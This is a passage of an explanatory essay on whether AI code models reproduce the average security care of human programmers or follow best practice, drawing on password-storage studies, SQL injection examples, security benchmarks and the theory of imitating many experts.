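# When AI models copy the average care of their training data and when they follow best practice: the evidence from code security

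## What does it mean for a model to copy average care, and why test it on security?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a news story, it produces a plausible next paragraph, and given a description of a small program, it produces the code. Developers build these models mainly from text and code that people have written, and programmers vary widely in how careful they are. Some check every piece of data that arrives from outside, while others check whatever they happen to remember. A model that learns from all of them could end up about as careful as the typical programmer, do whatever most programmers do, or do what a specialist would do.

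### How a model comes to write code

Imitation training is the main part of pretraining. The model sees the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model to make the fragment the author actually wrote slightly more probable. After enough of these adjustments, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model predicts its training documents very well. For code, those documents are largely public. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes one collection, The Stack, whose first version held six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. The public repositories behind such collections contain code with known flaws and mostly don't enforce secure practice. Imitation training doesn't correct for this, because it trains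 the model to predict what programmers wrote, whether or not the code is secure.

The trained model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature 1, the software picks continuations in proportion to their probabilities, so one with a probability of 30% appears about 30% of the time. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely continuation, so the 30% option rarely appears if another is more likely.

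Post-training covers everything afterwards. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. Post-training can therefore make a model more or less careful than imitation alone would, depending on which answers score well. Ji and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers often trained code models to do well on tests of whether code works, but seldom on tests of whether it is secure.

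### A database lookup, written two ways

Care is the habit of taking precautions without being asked, which is different from knowing how to take them. A driver may know about the blind spot and still change lanes without looking. Similarly, a model may explain a security flaw correctly in one conversation and write the same flaw into a program in the next.

Take a web page where a customer types a name and sees an account balance. The program has to put the name into a query in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. Here are two ways of doing it in Python:

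```
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The upper line builds the query by joining pieces of text. The lower line is a parameterised query: the question mark holds a place, and the database receives the name separately, as data. If the customer types Smith, both lines return Smith's balance. But suppose a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The joined query now ends in `WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, and since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row and the page can show everybody's balance. The parameterised query looks for a customer with that peculiar name and finds nobody. (An honest customer called O'Brien would also break the joined version, because of the apostrophe. A test that used only Smith and Jones would never reveal it.)

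Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The flaw that allows it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, links more than 28,000 reported cases to that entry. The flaw ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. But TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements* calls the attack fairly easy to prevent, and the Java fix in GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) uses the same question mark and a line that fills it in.

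So a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why a model writes the joined version. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from tests of 32 models on short programming tasks. Almost all the models failed to strip line breaks from text that goes into a web response header, which lets an attacker forge the rest of the response. Stripping them takes one extra step, which GPT-5 included in more than half of its working programs. The researchers concluded that the models did not fail for lack of capability.

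### Three hypotheses

Suppose that 30 of every 100 programmers in the training data would write the parameterised query for a task like this one, and that 70 of every 100 would take some other precaution, say scrambling passwords before storing them. (Both numbers are invented.) Three hypotheses about imitation then predict different behaviour:

- **The average author.** The model writes the safe query about 30% of the time and scrambles passwords about 70% of the time. Its care equals average care, task by task.
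- **The majority.** The model does whatever most authors do on each task, so it practically never writes the safe query and practically always scrambles the passwords. It can come out well above or well below the average author.
- **The suggested author.** The model writes like the kind of person who would have produced the text in front of it. Inside a project where every other query is parameterised it might write the safe query nine times in ten, and after a beginner's hurried snippet one time in ten.

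In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human chess games and showed that an ideal imitator of many experts reproduces the average of their behaviour, and that lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. The same model could therefore fit either the average or the majority hypothesis, depending on its temperature. The idea of a suggested author builds on *Language Models as Agent Models*, in which Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer some properties of a text's probable author, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. Marks and colleagues extend this idea to post-training, which they say refines one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate, the helpful assistant.

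The suggested author therefore changes whose habits the model copies, but the model could still copy either the average or the majority of that group. Experiments can still distinguish the three hypotheses. If the model matches the average author whatever the context, rewriting the surrounding code in a tidier style should not change the model's precautions. If it follows the majority, it should take a given precaution nearly always or nearly never on each task. Under all three hypotheses, the model follows best practice only if most authors already do or the prompt suggests a specialist, and post-training may override all three.

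### Why security, and where it misleads

Average care is easier to study in security than in, say, essay writing, where nobody agrees on which precautions a competent author takes. Security specialists have written down what they recommend for each flaw, and a researcher can often check by experiment whether a program has a given flaw. People who ask for code also tend to leave security out of the request. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, left it out of the requests in their benchmark, SusVibes, too. They searched open-source projects for features that a human programmer had first written with a security flaw and later repaired. They removed the feature's code from the version before the repair and asked an AI agent to rewrite it from a description of what the feature should do. They gave no hint about the danger, reasoning that ordinary users are typically unaware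 of it. Each of the 186 tasks therefore has both a careless human version and a repaired one.

Other benchmarks are less like everyday work. Ji and colleagues used 67 requests for C code, each meant to provoke a particular weakness, and they warn that such prompts don't necessarily resemble what an average user types. A high flaw rate on them is weak evidence of how often flaws turn up in everyday programming. They also distinguish a weakness from a vulnerability. An entry in the CWE catalogue describes a mistake that can lead to a vulnerability if an attacker finds and uses it, and many mistakes never lead to one.

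Good results can also mislead. In the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Python programs almost always specified the permitted algorithm when they checked a signed token, while programs in Go and C mostly didn't. The Python library won't read the token unless the algorithm is specified, so the Python result reflects the care of the library's designers.

It is hard to say how far any of this applies to care in general, because testing on security could understate or overstate how careful a model is. Average care may be unusually low in security, since an injection flaw doesn't show in ordinary use and programmers have less reason to avoid it than, for instance, a function that crashes on an empty file. But security also has catalogues of flaws, benchmarks and worried customers. Developers could train a model against those benchmarks until it writes programs free of SQL injection, without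 making it more careful about anything else.

### Three ways of checking, and what each one misses

Static analysis requires the fewest resources. A scanner such as Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL checks the code against rules for risky patterns without running it. It is well suited to finding the joined query, because the dangerous construction is visible in the code. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating flaws in generated code, contrasts such cases with flaws that consist of a missing check, which often leave no pattern for a rule to match. This is a serious limitation when studying omitted precautions.

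Scanner results can differ widely from those of other security checks. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three models, using a benchmark that has its own security tests. The scanners flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of the programs that failed those tests. On a second benchmark, whose makers had chosen tasks that trigger scanner warnings, the tools flagged at least three quarters of all working programs, and a language model acting as judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged ones safe. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked a sample by hand and confirmed flaws in 21 programs. CodeQL, which most earlier studies had relied on, caught 2 of them, Bandit 3 and a third scanner, Bearer, 9. The language model Llama 3.3 caught all 21, but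 it flagged every program in the sample. The programs came from a small, older model, but that does little to explain why the scanners missed so many flaws.

A clean scanner report is therefore only modest evidence that code is secure. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026), an AI agent exploited 83 (12.7%) of 654 Python files in which two scanners had found nothing. Most of those files came from a collection of deliberately risky code, so the figure doesn't transfer to everyday programs. It may also be too low for the collection itself, because the agent attacked only files that a language model had first flagged as suspicious. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 analysers and found that the makers of only 11.8% claim their tool has detected even one exploitable flaw.

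Hidden security tests run the program on an input crafted to trigger a particular flaw, and the model doesn't see them beforehand. For the lookup above, a test would submit the string with the stray quotation marks and fail the program if it returned other people's balances. In SusVibes the tests come from the programmers who repaired the original flaw. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. In one of their examples, an agent wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The check accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but it answered at once when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy calculation in that case to keep the response time similar. Without it, an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist.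 These tests find only the flaws that somebody thought to test for. They can also fail a sound program that solves the problem in an unexpected way, and the SusVibes team had to rewrite some of theirs for that reason.

Working exploits go a step further and attack the whole running application. A successful attack is about the strongest evidence of insecurity there is, but an attack can fail for several reasons. When Lunghi and colleagues gave a model scanner warnings while it was writing small web applications, the share of applications that the exploits broke fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. One warning concerned the network address on which the server listens, and by following it the model made many servers unreachable to both users and attackers. Even when the program runs, the attacker may have tried the wrong thing. Of the 394 suspected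 flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues attacked, 208 were never exploited, and they decline to count those as false alarms. Exploits also take much longer to run than scanners. In the same study, scanners checked all 1,355 files of the original collection in 77 seconds, while the search for candidates and the attacks took almost 29 hours.

Human experts can judge whether code is secure, but *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) argues that manual review is laborious and that its reliability needs checking. Lunghi and colleagues checked it by having two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, judge the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on 33. One judged 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so they differed mostly in how strict they were. Best practice is therefore somewhat unclear, even with written guidance.

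### Counting secure programs

If a model writes one program for each of 100 benchmark tasks and 80 of the programs do what was requested, its functional pass rate is 80%. If 30 of those 80 also pass the security check, its secure pass rate is 30%, provided the benchmark requires a program to work before it counts as secure. The secure share is the percentage of working programs that pass the security check, which here is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

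Some benchmarks leave out that requirement, which can badly distort the result. If 12 of the 20 broken programs also pass the security check, a count of security alone would give 42%. A model could raise that figure further by writing less code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program that returns a constant may never reach the dangerous operation. Dai and colleagues found a case where a method for making generated code safer had left only the import lines and the function's opening declaration, which would pass any security test.

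For a question about care, the secure share is usually more informative than the secure pass rate. Imagine a newer model that gets 96 tasks working, 36 of them securely. Its secure pass rate has risen from 30% to 36%, but its secure share is still 37.5%. The model programs better but takes precautions as often as before. The secure share can also mislead, since two models may succeed on different tasks, and the extra tasks the stronger one solves may be harder to secure. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them got working.

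All these figures assume one attempt per task. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs for each task and also asked how often at least one program in a batch would be both working and secure. If *b* of the 100 programs qualify, the chance that a random batch of *k* contains at least one of them is

1 − C(100 − *b*, *k*) / C(100, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With *b* = 5 the chance is 5% for a single attempt and about 97% for a batch of 50. The single attempt is what a user normally gets, so it comes closer to measuring care, while the batch of 50 measures whether the model can produce a secure solution at all. It is a lenient measure of knowledge, because a model can stumble on the secure version once in fifty tries without being able to tell that it is the better one.

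## How careful is the human code that models learn from?

A secure share of 37.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often human programmers write secure code. The most useful human baseline comes from experiments on password storage. Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues, mostly at the University of Bonn, gave much the same programming job to students, freelancers and company developers, and varied whether the instructions mentioned security.

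A careful site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and the site repeats the calculation at each login to compare the results. It also adds a salt, a random string that differs for each user, so that an attacker can't look up the hashes in a ready-made table. And it uses a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt, so that each guess takes longer. Naiakshina's team called a solution secure if it hashed the passwords at all, and separately scored its quality from 0 to 7, where 6 corresponds to the industry standard.

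### Students, freelancers and company developers

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) paid 40 computer science students to write the registration step of a social network, giving them up to eight hours. They asked 20 of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other 20 only that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces. Of the students asked for secure storage, 14 tried to protect the passwords and 12 succeeded. In the other group, two tried and neither succeeded.

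Ignorance explains only part of this. Of the 20 students without the instruction, eight didn't know that hashing and salting mattered. But three said they had cared more about getting the program to work, two said security wasn't part of the task, and three knew that the passwords needed protection and gave no reason for leaving it out. (These are the students' own accounts, and some may have been saving face.)

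Many students also said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers, who believed that real customers would use the code. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, later repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was a study. The results were similar:

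| Participants | Hashed when the task left security out | Hashed when the task asked for secure storage |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study, 2020 | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The 2019 row covers first submissions and leaves out one freelancer who suspected the job was part of a study. In total, 9 of 62 people hashed the passwords without being asked, and 40 of 63 did so when asked. The earlier example assumed that 70 of every 100 programmers would hash passwords before storing them, which looks far too high for these groups.

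Hashing is also a low standard for password security. In the 2019 freelancer study, only 2 of 21 freelancers reached six points without being asked for secure storage, and only 5 of 21 did when asked. The researchers also wrote back to the 18 freelancers who had delivered passwords in plain text and asked them to store the passwords securely. Of these, 12 then hashed the passwords, but only four reached six points. Several others used Base64, an encoding that anybody can reverse. One freelancer replied that the change was "a piece of cake" and ten minutes later had added MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. Asking therefore made people much more likely to take the precaution, but many still did it badly.

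The effect of asking may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the freelancers who accepted the job that asked for secure storage may already have been more confident about security. When offered €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted that job, compared with 12 of 18 for the job that didn't ask for secure storage. The groups are also small, and freelancers on one website don't represent programmers in general.

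In her dissertation, *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) reports that 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers. The security instruction still had a significant effect on the company developers. Professional experience seems to make developers more careful without removing the need to ask them for secure code.

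Some evidence suggests that this hasn't changed much since. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment from 2024 with 80 freelancers, who were free to use AI tools. In the group without any special instructions, 13 people reported using no AI. Three of them hashed the passwords unasked, about the same proportion as in 2019. The other ten started with plain text, and five of those reached six points once the researchers asked. That is better than in 2019, so knowledge (or the available libraries) may have improved while hashing passwords unasked stayed about as rare.

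Programmers would seem much more careful if we judged them by their own accounts instead of their code. Thirty of the freelancers hired in 2019 said that they store passwords securely even without being told to, but 14 of those 30 had first submitted an insecure solution.

### Flaws in public code

Programmers copy a lot of code, which spreads both good and bad habits. In the 2018 study, every student who stored passwords securely had copied the relevant code from the web. Naiakshina and colleagues traced 16 of the 2019 freelancers' password routines to online sources. Seven of these used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are both deliberately slow methods, and six used MD5.

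*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) measured how often Android apps contain insecure code copied from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with snippets of code. The researchers trained a classifier to judge whether security-related snippets were secure, then searched 1.3 million apps for copies of them. The paper reports that 15.4% of the apps contained such snippets, and that 97.9% of those apps, or roughly 15% of all the apps, contained at least one insecure snippet. The 97.9% is a share of apps rather than snippets, so it includes any app with ten secure snippets and one insecure one.

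A controlled experiment also supports this. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, Acar and colleagues gave 54 developers four security-related tasks in an Android app and assigned them different reference material. Those who had to use Stack Overflow wrote less secure code.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a collection made for training models and the successor to the one described earlier. They looked up each file in World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects, to see whether anybody had changed it later. Programmers save each change with a short message, so the researchers searched these messages for words like "fix" and "bug", and for CVE numbers. A CVE number identifies a particular vulnerability in a product, while a CWE number identifies a type of flaw.

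The cleaned and deduplicated version of the collection has 87.2 million files. In a random sample, about 10% of the files had a newer version, and for roughly one in seven of these outdated files, a newer version fixed a bug. Across the whole cleaned version, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had a later fix for a known vulnerability. These fixes covered 6,947 different CVE numbers.

That is a minimum, though it seems tiny next to the password results. The method finds a flaw only if somebody discovered it, gave it a number, fixed it and mentioned the number in the message. A flaw in the login page of an abandoned student project will probably never go through all those steps. About 53% of the sampled files were first versions that nobody had changed, so a search for later fixes can't find anything wrong with them. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect these files were little used and little tested,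 but say this is an inference. They also assume, without having tested it, that training on flawed files makes a model's code less secure.

The count also has a different denominator from average care, which is the share of authors who take a precaution when the task calls for it. Most source files never handle a password or build a database query, so their authors have no chance to omit the precautions those tasks require. To measure average care in password hashing, for example, somebody would have to find every place in a corpus that calls for hashing and count how many use it. Neither the count of CVE fixes nor the count of Android apps does this.

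### Why there is no single average

Even for one precaution, the rate depends heavily on which developers are studied and how. The table shows 0 to 24%, but in an experiment by Acar and colleagues, cited by Naiakshina and colleagues, 162 of 307 users of the code-hosting site GitHub (53%) stored login details securely. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), 38% of developers remembered to hash passwords but only 14% remembered the salt. Averaging these results would be pointless because the studies differ in their tasks, instructions and definitions of secure.

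How careful code looks depends heavily on the programmer's tools. Bcrypt libraries generate a salt automatically, and PBKDF2 requires the programmer to supply one. So all the 2019 freelancers who used either one had some kind of salt, compared with only 3 of the 17 who used other hash functions. As with the signed tokens in Python, some of the apparent care is the work of the library's designers.

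This makes differences between programming languages hard to interpret. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an executive of the security company Veracode notes that models do especially badly on Java. He argues that Java's training data must contain more vulnerabilities, because people were writing Java before flaws such as SQL injection were widely known. That is plausible, but he gives no count of flaws in Java code. The evidence from human-written code is mixed. Naiakshina and colleagues cite two studies. Finifter and Wagner compared nine versions of the same web application, written in Java, Perl and PHP, and found no link between language and security. Bau and colleagues found more vulnerabilities in applications written in PHP. Nine programs are too few to rule out a difference, and programmers who choose PHP may differ from those who choose Java in other ways.

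Finifter and Wagner also found that automatic protections in web frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications) prevented many types of flaw but did little for password storage. So the same programmer, working in the same language, may look careful about one flaw because the framework prevents it automatically, and careless about another because avoiding it depends on remembering an extra step.

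Developers also tend to take more care when more is at stake. Bonneau and Preibusch surveyed 150 websites and found the worst password practices on sites with little reason to care about security, such as newspapers. Sites that held payment details made safer choices. A corpus made up mostly of hobby projects would presumably contain less careful code, on average, than a bank's private codebase, which public collections don't include.

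A model learns from files, and some authors write far more of them than others. The people who assemble the training data also decide how many copies of the same code to keep. If one careless login routine appears in a thousand projects, it could count a thousand times or, after thorough deduplication, once. The average author in the training data may therefore differ from the average programmer, even if the data includes every public project.

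### Expert advice and deliberate mistakes

Public text also contains plenty of careful work. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for web security, and NIST, the American standards institute, both publish detailed advice on passwords, and web text collected for pretraining very likely includes some of it. However, *Let's Hash* (Geierhaas, Ortloff and colleagues, 2022) reports that programmers often find official guidance more secure than informal sources but harder to use. The researchers built a website with secure snippets ready to copy and tested it on 179 freelancers. Depending on the task and the version of the site, its users were 5 to 32 times as likely to write secure code as freelancers who relied on their usual sources.

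Security fixes are another source of expert material. For the cleaned version of The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus found 11,907 commits that fixed a file and named the vulnerability. About 42% of the sampled files were revisions of earlier ones, although most revisions have nothing to do with security. When a collection includes both versions of a file and the commit message, a model can be trained on the mistake, the correction and the reason for it.

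Review comments, in which one programmer criticises another's code, are less reliable. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes an experiment in which 44 freelancers reviewed a snippet that stored passwords insecurely. The pattern of awareness and prompting resembled that in the programming experiments, so reviewers may also overlook security until somebody brings it up.

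Some public code is insecure on purpose, such as WebGoat, a Java application that people use to practise finding vulnerabilities. The Veracode executive argues that models treat such code as a legitimate way to answer a request. But WebGoat's flaws come with lessons that explain them. A model that uses this context could learn that such code belongs in a security exercise, and even learn what the flaws look like, while a model that learned only how often each pattern occurs would treat WebGoat like any other insecure code.

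### What the three hypotheses predict

Suppose a model learned password storage entirely from people like those in the table. If it hashed passwords as often as they did, it would do so about 15% of the time when the request didn't mention security and about 63% of the time when the request asked for it. If it did what most of them did, it would never hash passwords unasked and always hash them when asked. It would still usually miss the industry standard, as most of the freelancers did in 2019 even with an explicit instruction.

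If the model instead imitated the kind of author its context suggested, it would almost never hash passwords in what looked like a student exercise, and would hash them more often in what looked like a company's product. It might well score six points after a page written in the style of OWASP's advice. If the surrounding code resembled WebGoat, it could write the flaw deliberately.

In each of these experiments, people were careful mainly when asked, and a model that imitated them faithfully would be too. So if a model writes insecure code by default and secure code after a security reminder, this doesn't show that training gave it better or worse habits than its human sources.

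The researchers knew what each participant had been asked to do, but a source file usually contains the code without the request. A model could learn that requests for security go with more careful code only from material that contains both, such as a forum question with its answers or a file whose opening comment lists the requirements.

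## What does theory predict about a model that imitates many authors?

A model trained on the work of many programmers has no single person to copy. Zhang and colleagues worked out what a perfect imitator would do in that position, and when it could outperform the people it learned from. They call every source of training data an "expert", however bad, so a programmer who stores passwords in plain text is as much an expert here as one who uses bcrypt.

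### Why a perfect imitator is only average

Suppose there are *k* experts. Given a task *x*, expert *i* writes the solution *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). To produce a training example, pick a task, pick one of the experts at random with equal chances, and record what that expert writes. The probability of seeing solution *y* for task *x* is then the average of the experts' probabilities, which is called a mixture:

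*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) · [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, the score in imitation training is best when the model's probabilities equal *f̄* exactly. Any other probabilities give too much weight to some solutions and too little to others.

The theory also needs a measure of quality, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). For security, let the reward be 1 if the solution is secure and 0 if it is flawed. An expert's average reward is then simply the share of that expert's solutions that are secure. The proof that the imitator can't beat the best expert takes four steps:

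1. At temperature 1, the model draws its solutions from *f̄*, so its expected reward on task *x* is the sum over all solutions *y* of *f̄*(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*).
2. Replace *f̄* with its definition and add up each expert's terms separately. The sum becomes (1/*k*) times the total of the experts' own expected rewards on that task.
3. Average over all tasks. The model's average reward equals the average of the experts' average rewards.
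4. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one expert does as well as the model or better.

If three programmers write the safe database query 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly writes it 50% of the time. The average-author hypothesis is therefore mathematically true of a perfect imitator. Making the model larger or training it on more data from the same three people would only bring it closer to 50%.

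### Why low temperature works like a vote

Temperature changes this because the model no longer draws from *f̄* itself. The usual formula raises each option's probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring. Two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0.1 they become about 98% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable option takes everything. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

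The most probable option under *f̄* is the one with the most total support from the experts. Each expert in effect has one vote and may split it among several options. "Majority vote" is a slightly loose term for this, since an option can win with far less than half the votes if the rest are scattered among other options.

This makes the vote accurate when mistakes are random. In one of the paper's cases, each expert answers perfectly on a separate part of the tasks and guesses everywhere else. With ten such experts and 30 possible answers, the right answer gets 10% of the vote from the one expert who knows it and another 3% from the guesses of the other nine, while each wrong answer gets only 3%. A model sampled near temperature 0 therefore picks the right answer every time, even though each expert is wrong on most tasks.

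In general, a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable option. That condition can fail, because if most experts choose the same wrong answer, lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

### The chess test

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained small models to predict the written record of each game one character at a time. They gave the models no rules and no player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

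At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the model trained on the weaker players, that is a gain of up to 500 points, enough that it should win nearly every game against them. These two models outperformed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them at any temperature.

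The researchers attribute the gains to how weak players lose. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players make different blunders. A model that imitates them all therefore gives each particular blunder little weight, and a low temperature removes it. Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning fit this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the model's estimated chances by only 2.15 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 points in some.

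The researchers attribute the third model's result to less varied data. In common positions, the group rated up to 1000 chose the widest range of moves and the group rated up to 1500 chose the narrowest. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The 1500-rated players probably all lack the same skills, so a vote among them can't supply those skills.

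This is plausible, but the comparison includes only three models and mostly covers openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The models may also have been too small to play much above a rating of 1,500 on any data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on games with an average rating of 1,690, and it stayed below that level.

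### Mistakes that authors share

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outdo the sources it imitates. They tested each with simulated experts that wrote short texts about invented people and places.

**Denoising** is the vote described above. It requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated, so that one expert's mistake doesn't make another expert more likely to make the same one. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1.

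**Selection** works when people write mostly about what they know. Imagine a database specialist who secures 90% of database queries but only 20% of web forms, and a web specialist with the opposite record. If both write equally about everything, a model that imitates both perfectly secures 55% of each. If each specialist writes 90% of the code in their own field, the model secures 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of each, even at temperature 1. Either specialist alone would secure only 55% of an equal mix of the two. The proof about averages doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about every task.

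For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both at temperature 1 requires the following quantity, averaged over tasks, to be positive:

(reward of *a* − reward of *b*) × (share written by *a* − share written by *b*)

The better expert on a task must also tend to write more about it. In the simulation, a model trained on the writing of experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts was nearly perfect, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects.

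**Generalisation** means combining facts that no single expert has put together. One expert might know which country a city is in, and another might know who governs that country. A model trained on both answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. This route has more to do with knowledge than with care.

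Of the three, denoising looks the least promising for security. Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. This is especially clear with forgotten precautions, because a chess player can blunder in many ways but there is basically one way to forget to hash a password. In the password experiments, 53 of the 62 people who weren't asked for security left it out. Selection would help if careful programmers wrote most of the code that handles passwords and database queries. That may be true in banking, but login pages are also a standard exercise for beginners.

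The way in which flaws are spread across tasks therefore matters as much as their average rate. Suppose each task offers one choice between a safe version and a flawed one, and the model has learned exactly how often the authors choose each. (The percentages in the first two rows are invented, and the last row roughly matches the password experiments.)

| How often authors write the flaw | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 0.5 | Model near temperature 0 |
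|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every task | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 75% on half the tasks, 5% on the other half | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 85% on every task | 85% | 97% | 100% |

In the top row, the safe version is more common on every task. In the middle row, the authors are just as careful on average, but the flawed version is more common on half the tasks, so the model does worse than the authors it copied. Near temperature 0, the model's flaw rate depends only on the share of tasks on which most authors make the mistake. With an average flaw rate of 40% among the authors, that share can be anything from zero to just under 80%. It comes close to 80% if the authors err slightly more than half the time on nearly 80% of the tasks and never on the others.

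So predicting a model's flaw rate at low temperature requires knowing how often its training data includes each precaution in each kind of task, not just the average care across the data.

### Does lower temperature make code safer?

If only a minority of authors take a precaution, raising the temperature should make it appear more often in a model's output. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, found this when they tested eight older code models of 1 to 16 billion parameters at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Each model received 81 requests for Python code, each associated with a known type of flaw. They counted a program as a success if it compiled and passed their security scanners. All eight models succeeded more often at temperature 1 than at 0, and the largest, CodeGen2 16B, went from 36% to 80%. Secure ways of calling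 a library that occurred in less than 5% of the training data also became more common in the output, rising from 12.4% to 28.7%.

The direction of the effect fits the vote, but the effect is too large for a simple vote to explain. At temperature 1, CodeGen2 16B failed about 20% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, a vote between one good and one bad option could then fail on at most 40% of tasks, but the model failed on 64%, so something else must have contributed. Lee and colleagues report that the effect remains when they account for programs that don't compile, so broken code doesn't seem to explain it. The results also contain a discrepancy, since the six success rates for this model average 62%, while the paper gives 67% for the same programs taken together.

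*DeepGuard* (2026) reports the opposite result for its method of training models to write more secure code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the secure pass rate by about 12 percentage points. Security training may have made the safe version the majority choice, in which case a low temperature should help. But Lee and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these still did better at high temperatures. CodeGen2 16B, trained with the method that worked best for it, succeeded 47% of the time at temperature 0 and 88% at temperature 1. The two studies used different models, tasks and security checks, so it is hard to tell why they disagree.

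### The vote is over fragments

Part of the difficulty may be that software applies temperature to each token (a fragment of text) separately, not to whole programs. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this isn't the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, although people often assume it is.

Suppose 40% of authors store passwords in plain text, 30% use bcrypt and 30% use PBKDF2, and all programs of one kind are identical. In a vote over whole programs, plain text wins with 40%, although 60% of authors hash the password. Now suppose the model writes fragment by fragment, and both kinds of hashing program begin with the same fragment, such as a call to `hash_password`. That fragment has 60% support, so near temperature 0 the model picks it and goes on to hash the password. But if the two kinds of hashing program begin by importing different libraries,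 the hashing vote splits at the first fragment and plain text wins.

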